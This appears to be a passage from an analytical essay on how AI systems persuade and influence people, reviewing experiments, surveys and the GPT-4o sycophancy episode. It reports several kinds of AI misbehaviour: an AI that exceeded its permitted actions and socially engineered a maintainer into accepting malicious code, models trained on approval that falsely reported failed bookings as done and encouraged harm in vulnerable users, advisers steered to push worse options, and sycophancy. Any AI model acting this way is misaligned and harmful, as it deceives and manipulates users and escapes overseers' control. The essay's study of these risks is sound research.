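The writer Tadepalli (2026) makes the fullest sceptical argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. He accepts that AI systems out-argue experts in experiments. But he argues that if the experiments were a good guide to real life, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems.

Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. He argues that successful AI persuasion would have shown up as a late swing towards the Republicans, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

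This evidence is weaker than it looks. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Elections also depend on so many things that a one-point effect in either direction couldn't be detected from the result.

Tadepalli's figures on conversation are more informative. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Campaigns are using such chatbots even when they have doubts about AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI" and whose team used them anyway. But voters already get many political texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that getting up to five a day made her "super, super annoyed".

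Tadepalli calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have volunteered their attention, and he suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their views very firmly. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, agrees in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

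*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will tend to reinforce people's existing patterns of behaviour. Most people follow little political news, and the paper predicts that this will continue however widely they use AI. An assistant that answers its users' questions will therefore spend little time on politics. However, the paper warns that governments which control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the technology itself, without having to send people any messages.

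People may also resent attempts to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered important. The descriptions varied in whether a person or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged contact by a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. People reacted more negatively in the same five ways when the contact was openly meant to persuade rather than inform.

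These results suggest that AI outreach could reduce goodwill toward a campaign. It is less clear whether it would also reduce the campaign's reach, because the consistent penalty for AI didn't extend to people's stated willingness to take part. The dislike also seems to have little effect once a conversation is under way. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that presented itself as an AI was exactly as persuasive, on average, as one that claimed to be human.

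### Covert persuasion in the wild

The best-known covert test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a mark called a delta to any comment that changed their view (*I understand your perspective*, 2026).

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum for about four months from November 2024, without telling its users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that these comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers abandoned their plan to publish.

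The invented identities count as deception under every account of manipulation described earlier, so the experiment is evidence that covert AI manipulation can work on people who don't know they are in a study. The result is still compatible with Kalla's, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has already chosen a topic, given their reasons and asked for counterarguments. The AI accounts never had to wait for the subject to come up. A delta also records only what someone says on the day, whereas Kalla measured attitudes across all his users, including the uninterested ones.

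Covert influence campaigns have often failed. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, and by Tadepalli's account none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

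Other uses target potential recruits or employers rather than public opinion. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment, and of state-linked groups using it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. The institute cautions that these reports don't show how effective the influence is.

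### What the sceptics' evidence leaves open

Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may use an assistant. Whether small shifts add up over that time depends on how fast they fade. Suppose hidden arguments add the same amount each month and the total after two months is one point, as in Kalla's experiment. If nothing faded, the total after a year would be six points. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, roughly the rate in the levers study, the total would level off at about 1.2 points, because each month's gain would soon only replace what had faded. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the effect faded more slowly, with 57% left after five weeks. At that rate, the total would level off at about 1.5 points.

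The real total could be somewhat higher. In the longest follow-up of the experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, more than a steady monthly loss would leave. Still, six points a year looks unlikely on current evidence.

The number of issues an assistant influences may matter more than how long people are exposed to it. Kalla tested a single economic policy, but an assistant with a general political lean could push users in the same direction on hundreds of questions, including many on which they have no settled view. A one-point shift on each question would be hard to detect on any single one. Nobody has yet tested this kind of lean in a field experiment.

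The absence of detected campaigns is weak evidence too. Investigators find clumsy operations more easily than skilful ones, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a one-point shift. But someone who treats every failure to find persuasion as a sign that it is well hidden can't be proved wrong. Kalla's experiment was designed to detect hidden influence, and it found very little.

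People also start political conversations with AI themselves, which campaigns find it hard to get them to do. McQue reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for information about the midterms, and that some chatbots recommended candidates. Whether these conversations change people's opinions is less certain. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model clearly shifted opinions when told to argue for a side, but not when it only gave information. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted even when the AI had no instruction to persuade. A chatbot's answer to a sincere question about whom to vote for falls somewhere between the situations these two studies tested, and Kalla's estimate for topics that arise in passing is a poor guide to its effect.

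Finally, average effects on the public matter little if the aim is to influence a few people with power. The AI Security Institute reports that, in a test in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity problem went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering (tricking people) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It needed only that one person's approval. A campaign directed at a minister could likewise concentrate on the minister and a handful of advisers, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which an AI also works on a leader's allies and constituents. Reply rates of 1% don't matter if the target already consults an assistant every day. However, a minister has firmer opinions than most survey participants and has staff whose job includes challenging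 arguments.

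## Influence through advice and attachment

People bring an AI adviser the questions they want answered, so it doesn't have to wait for a particular topic to come up, as a chatbot with a hidden argument does. In the clearest test so far of how much such advice matters, 86% of professional analysts' final choices matched the option their AI agent happened to favour.

### The analysts and the coin flip

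People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what caused what) to carry out a realistic analysis using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

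The client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had paid to join. The board wanted to know whether to expand or close the service, and would expand it if it raised farm productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't defined productivity, so each analyst had to make four decisions before making a recommendation, each between two defensible options. The last column of the table gives the share of analysts who went with the agent, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a somewhat sensational Chinese news report on the trial.

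| Decision | First option | Second option | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally | By how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

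Each decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

Without the analysts' knowledge, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the best case the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly went against that option.

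If the agent had no influence, the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time. The main measure was the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. With 86% agreement, that is roughly 86 minus 14, or 72 percentage points. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference is plausibly between 60 and 83 points, and even 60 would be very large.

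In 38 cases an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave one. When the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. Claude wrote the code for it, then argued for a different choice on two decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

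Afterwards, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had always accepted the agent's view were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had rejected it at least once.

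### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured, and this had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' planned analysis, the difference was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5%.

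This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the analysts' estimate. By the time they reached the recommendation, the estimate was either above or below the board's threshold, which left little to decide. Using only the leans on the four earlier decisions, Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. They didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86%.

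The trial has other weaknesses. It had 50 participants, just under a third of whom had two years' experience or less, and it used one task with made-up data. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, adds that the researchers publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. Late registration seems unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points, but it matters more for a borderline result like the one on the final recommendation.

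Unlike an ordinary coding agent, the agent was also told to take sides. But ordinary agents have leans too. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. This is relevant to premise 5, which requires consistent leans, but it doesn't show that the leans serve any goal. They may just be habits from the statistics papers the model was trained on.

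### Deference or learning?

The analysts may not have done anything wrong. They were new to farming, both options were defensible, and the agent gave honest reasons. A junior doctor who adopts a consultant's preferred treatment after hearing the reasons for it has learned something, and will probably give the next patient the same reasons without crediting the consultant. Similarly, the 77% who repeated the agent's arguments may simply have understood them.

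This is probably not the whole explanation, because a coin flip decided which case each analyst heard. About half heard the case for yield per hectare and the rest heard the case for yield per unit of cost, and around nine in ten were persuaded whichever case they heard. If they had weighed both cases, the agent's preference should have mattered much less. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. It also usually spoke first, and KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal people hear to pull their judgement towards it.

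So there was probably a good deal of deference, meaning that people adopted the model's lean without judging the question themselves, along with some one-sided learning. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along", and a questionnaire about reasons can't settle it, because someone who merely went along can still repeat an argument. Asking the analysts for the best case against their choice would reveal more, because someone who had really considered both options could give one.

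The coin flip determined most of the analysis whether the analysts were learning from one side of the case or just saving effort, but the fix depends on which they were doing. If they were learning, an agent that presents both sides would help. If they were saving effort, they might skim both sides and take whichever the agent put first.

It is harder to say whether this was manipulation. Much like the coin-flipping pension adviser in the earlier example, the agent was open about what it recommended and gave true reasons, but nothing prompted the analysts to ask for reasons against its recommendations.

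### Advisers with a hidden aim

Following the agent could hardly harm the analysts, since neither option was wrong. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested a more harmful case, in which AI advisers had instructions to steer people towards a worse option. The journal *PNAS* published their experiment in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it.

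The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. The worse options included a product that didn't exist, a product that locked the buyer into a subscription, and ways of coping such as avoidance and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser for at least ten turns.

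One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden target among the inferior options, and its instructions described a scoring system that gave 100 points if the participant ended up preferring the target, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same hidden aim plus a set of established influence tactics. The advisers all had the participants' personality profiles.

The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics made no reliable difference. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that telling Gemini to manipulate people made it little or no more effective, and it suggests that searching for manipulative techniques could miss much of the harm a misaligned adviser does.

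In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 76%, compared with 87%. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. But a company would have struggled to identify a bad adviser from satisfaction ratings, especially for emotional advice, where one misaligned adviser scored almost the same as the neutral one.

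These were hypothetical choices, and people may be more careful with their own money. The analysts' trial is better in this respect because it recorded what professionals actually did in an hour of work, even though the farms were imaginary. But it can't show whether people resist *bad* advice, while Sabour and colleagues' experiment, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, can. The shifts of up to 38 points are smaller than the analysts' 72, as one would expect if people are harder to sway when they have a better option. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

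In both experiments, researchers gave the model its bias. The experiments show what would happen if an assistant had a hidden aim, whether from a company or a training accident, but they are not evidence that ordinary assistants have one.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tested whether models use persuasive techniques without being told to. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and things they wanted explained. They then used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

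The test found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Its list of techniques includes giving a logical argument, citing evidence and offering encouragement, and almost any adviser would do at least one of these. Because nearly every reply contained a listed technique, the test can't distinguish a pushy answer from a good one. The users were simulated, so the test also couldn't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

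Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the models' replies but in only 23% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal stories, and sometimes used threats, which the models never did. The models used encouragement in 53% of replies in mental health conversations, compared with 20% overall. So by default, models write in the information-heavy style that worked best in the experiments on overt persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this style may also be why people see models as impartial.

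### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The best evidence about real users comes from Anthropic's analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for signs of disempowerment, by which it means that interacting with the AI leads people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. After filtering out purely technical chats, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of these.

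Reality distortion concerns what people believe. It is severe when, for example, a user with common symptoms fears they have a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats. Value judgement distortion concerns how people judge what is good or important, and includes Claude calling a partner "toxic" or telling someone what to prioritise in a relationship. Action distortion concerns what people do, as when Claude writes a complete message to a user's partner and the user sends it unchanged, although it doesn't reflect the user's values.

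| Type of distortion | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, followed by those about society, culture and health.

The distortion is called "potential" because the researchers could see that a conversation was of a kind likely to distort someone's beliefs, but usually not whether it had done so. With so many users, even a low rate could mean many cases. If ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each had one conversation a week, and the rate of reality distortion were the same as in the study, there would be more than 500,000 severe potential cases every week. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's rate is the same.

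In a smaller number of cases, people appeared to have acted, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some regretted it, and one told Claude, "you made me do stupid things".

Anthropic also looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they still held the beliefs. People choose which chats to rate, so the sample isn't representative. The finding is still consistent with Sabour and colleagues' result, and it covers real decisions.

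Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or may have changed which conversations they rate.

Unlike in the analysts' trial, Claude mostly wasn't pushing anyone in a particular direction in these cases. Users asked what to do or whether they were right, and Claude obliged. The most common mechanism for reality distortion was sycophancy, which strengthens whatever the user already believes. A sycophantic model may do serious harm to individuals, but it will encourage one person to leave a marriage and another to stay, so its effects on a whole society won't all be in the same direction. The consistent leans in premise 5 are a separate danger, and these figures are little evidence of how common they are.

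An experiment with 4,088 people found that AI models' influence on opinions resembled that of deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, questions experts and discusses an issue before giving its views again. Supporters of these polls regard the changes of opinion as an improvement because people have learned about the issue and thought about it. If conversations with AI often work this way, much of their influence is welcome. However, the organisers of a deliberative poll normally have people from different sides check the briefing material, while a chatbot's answer reaches the user without anyone from an opposing side having seen it.

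### Attachment

People who grow fond of an adviser have a reason to keep coming back, however good or bad the advice is. In Anthropic's data, about 1 in 1,200 conversations showed severe attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence. Both were associated with a higher potential for distortion. But lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to become attached and to ask for risky advice, so the association doesn't show that attachment causes distortion.

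To find out what causes attachment, researchers have to vary the AI's behaviour. The AI Security Institute did this in randomised trials with 3,532 people, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trials varied relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites the user to treat the model as a social partner. The researchers used a steering vector, which is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that is associated with a particular trait. Adding more or less of the pattern while the model writes strengthens or weakens the trait.

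The researchers borrowed the distinction between liking something and wanting it from the study of addiction. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but they showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They also came to see the model more as a friend and less as a tool. The month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

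Moderate levels of relationship-seeking produced the most enjoyment and attachment, perhaps because a model that gushes is off-putting. This makes it harder to rely on users to spot the problem themselves, since the most effective version is not the most obvious one. Companies also have commercial reasons to build models that people return to.

This means an assistant can give people a reason to keep consulting it even as they enjoy it less, and each consultation is another chance for its leanings to influence them. None of this proves, however, that attached users follow advice more readily.

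### Why advice may be the stronger route

Kalla's hidden persuader barely moved political attitudes in eight weeks, while the analysts' agent settled most of an analysis in about an hour. The comparison isn't fair, because people are much more likely to already have views on economic policy than on how to weight farms in a cooperative. But there are reasons to think the difference in topic doesn't explain the whole gap.

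People who ask for advice have raised the relevant question themselves, are paying attention, and want to reach a decision. A person loses nothing by ignoring an unwanted political text, but someone who ignores an adviser has to do the work alone. In the analysts' trial, those using Claude typically took 65 minutes, while another 11 who chose to work without AI took 90. Six of those 11 made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude. The 11 weren't randomly assigned, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the analysts. Still, an analyst who has seen such results has good reason to keep using the agent despite its biases.

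Checking the advice also takes effort. A reviewer checking the code for bugs would not catch the choice of yield per hectare, because it was a judgement call. The data scientist Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while resting on judgement calls that its author barely considered. To see how much the four decisions mattered, an analyst would have to run all 16 combinations, since each decision had two options. The agent could do most of that work quickly, but somebody has to think to ask for it and then decide which of the 16 results the board should see.

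In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

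## Commercial success as a source of influence

Firms face a similar trade-off between speed and scrutiny when they decide how much to automate. Premise 3 is that commercial success spreads the systems that win users, and that the influence gained this way is hard to withdraw. The evidence that commercial success spreads these systems is fairly good. The claim that their influence is hard to withdraw looks weak for any single model and more plausible for AI assistants as a whole, although nobody has tried to withdraw them all.

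### Four steps from popularity to dependence

The mechanism has four steps:

1. Developers train models on what users like, going by ratings and by which versions people come back to.
2. The systems that keep their users spread, and the others lose ground.
3. Users and firms hand the successful systems more of their decisions.
4. People arrange their work and lives around these systems, so withdrawing them becomes costly.

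None of these steps requires a system that wants influence. Similarly, sugar became common in processed food because people bought more of the food that contained it.

The best-known source for the early steps is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines trying to get a man called Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error suits this task, because anyone can test different messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded.

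Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can easily measure and what they actually want. Companies would still deliver value as measured by profit, but eventually they would do so mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. Christiano also describes systems that seek influence for themselves, but the argument about measurement doesn't depend on them. It applies to a thumbs-up rating, which records whether someone liked an answer at the time and is only loosely related to whether the answer was true or helped them.

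*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the later steps. It argues that a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to rivals that let AI systems make decisions faster and more cheaply. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it. By the time anyone wants to reverse the decision, few people may still know how to do the work.

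Individuals face a version of the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companions can supply affection and patience that many people can't easily get from other humans. And if most discussion and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who avoid them will miss much of what others are doing. They compare this dependence to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. They think the process could end in humanity permanently losing control of its future, a far stronger claim than premise 3.

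Companies also describe the later steps, but they present them as good news. OpenAI says ChatGPT began as "a tool for curiosity" and became "infrastructure". A company has reasons to call its product indispensable, so this is better evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for than of how dependent its users are.

### How a small difference in retention adds up

Suppose two assistants each start with a million users and gain no new ones. Assistant A keeps 92% of its users each month, and assistant B keeps 90%.

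| Month | Users of A | Users of B | A's share of remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 12 | 368,000 | 282,000 | 57% |
| 24 | 135,000 | 80,000 | 63% |

A difference of two percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice from one month to the next, gives A nearly two-thirds of the remaining users after two years. Whatever gives A its advantage spreads, whether that is accuracy or flattery, and flattery can spread even if nobody at either company intended it.

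The example exaggerates in one respect, because it leaves out new users. If both assistants attracted the same number of new users every month, A's share would level off at about 56%. But if new users come mainly through recommendations from existing users, A's share keeps growing.

Developers can make this kind of selection much faster with A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a small group of users and compare the group's behaviour with everyone else's. Bad versions then disappear in days, without any company going out of business. Which versions count as bad depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

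People return to tools because they are useful, but also out of habit or loneliness. In the attachment experiments described earlier, people wanted more of a companion even as they enjoyed it less. Counting return visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### What training on approval produces

An early experiment showed how badly training a model for users' approval can go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Llama that already had safety training. The model wrote replies, other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings over several rounds.

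In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

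At first, all of the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did, and gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Someone checking conversations at random would come across a targeted user only about once in every 50.

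The obvious remedies had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but did more to steer people away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

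Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to be exploitable. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is trained on ratings that reward manipulation, but not how common such ratings are. They argue that a few are enough for a model to learn to manipulate. The models they tested were also small by today's standards. A current developer would have better filters, but also a model better at evading them.

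In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different members of the public. They then trained the model on the winning versions. In the more effective of their two methods, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

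The table gives the results for that method. The third column shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o found that a text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
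| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's most alarming figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Nearly tripling the rate is serious if a model writes millions of posts, but more than 95% of the posts were still free of disinformation. Llama became more accurate on the same task while winning more contests. In sales, Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in popularity, so the falsehoods can't have done much to win customers.

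The paper's summary also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from models trained by different methods. The election figures also come from two different models. The general finding still holds, since problem behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou examined. They also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the training did make the pitches more appealing to people, but this check covered only one model and one task, and it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

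Companion apps have a clear commercial reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations on popular companion apps in which the user said goodbye. In more than a third, the companion responded with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such appeals made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The appeals also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which a company would miss if it measured only the length of conversations.

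### The GPT-4o case

The best real example of these pressures is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

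OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They add that the A/B test had compared several candidates, and that the winner was the one that made people more likely to come back every day. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it.

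Once everybody had the update, the most vocal users hated it. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. But the earlier version was also too sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, which users had received along with the flattery.

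In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users were distraught. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one who wrote that it "feels like someone died". Others had practical complaints. One customer had used different models for different jobs and cancelled a subscription when OpenAI removed them overnight.

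Altman soon gave in. Willison (2025), a software developer, records on his blog that Altman announced GPT-4o would return for paying customers while OpenAI watched how many people used it, and later promised "plenty of notice" before any removal. Altman also said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes him as a bit surprised by how strongly people felt.

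That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The second removal went better for OpenAI. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure may understate its popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and doesn't say whether the 0.1% is a share of all users or only of those customers. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group begged Altman to keep it. He refused, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers could still use it in their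 own products.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT even though it had some of the most devoted users of any AI model. This suggests that AI influence can be withdrawn, and it counts against the strongest versions of premise 3. But OpenAI's first attempt to remove the model failed within days, and it succeeded only after spending months making the replacements more appealing to the users who had protested. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

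GPT-4o disappeared, but its successors kept some of the traits people had liked. The four steps select for traits, so what they select can outlast any particular model. A model can be warm without flattering people, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite outside tests in which GPT-5 handled mental health problems better than GPT-4o had. A developer that knows which trait is causing harm can try to remove it and keep the rest. Most of GPT-4o's users moved to another OpenAI model, so the company kept its influence over them.

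### Agents and advertising

Newer AI products can act on people's ideas, whereas GPT-4o could only praise them. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

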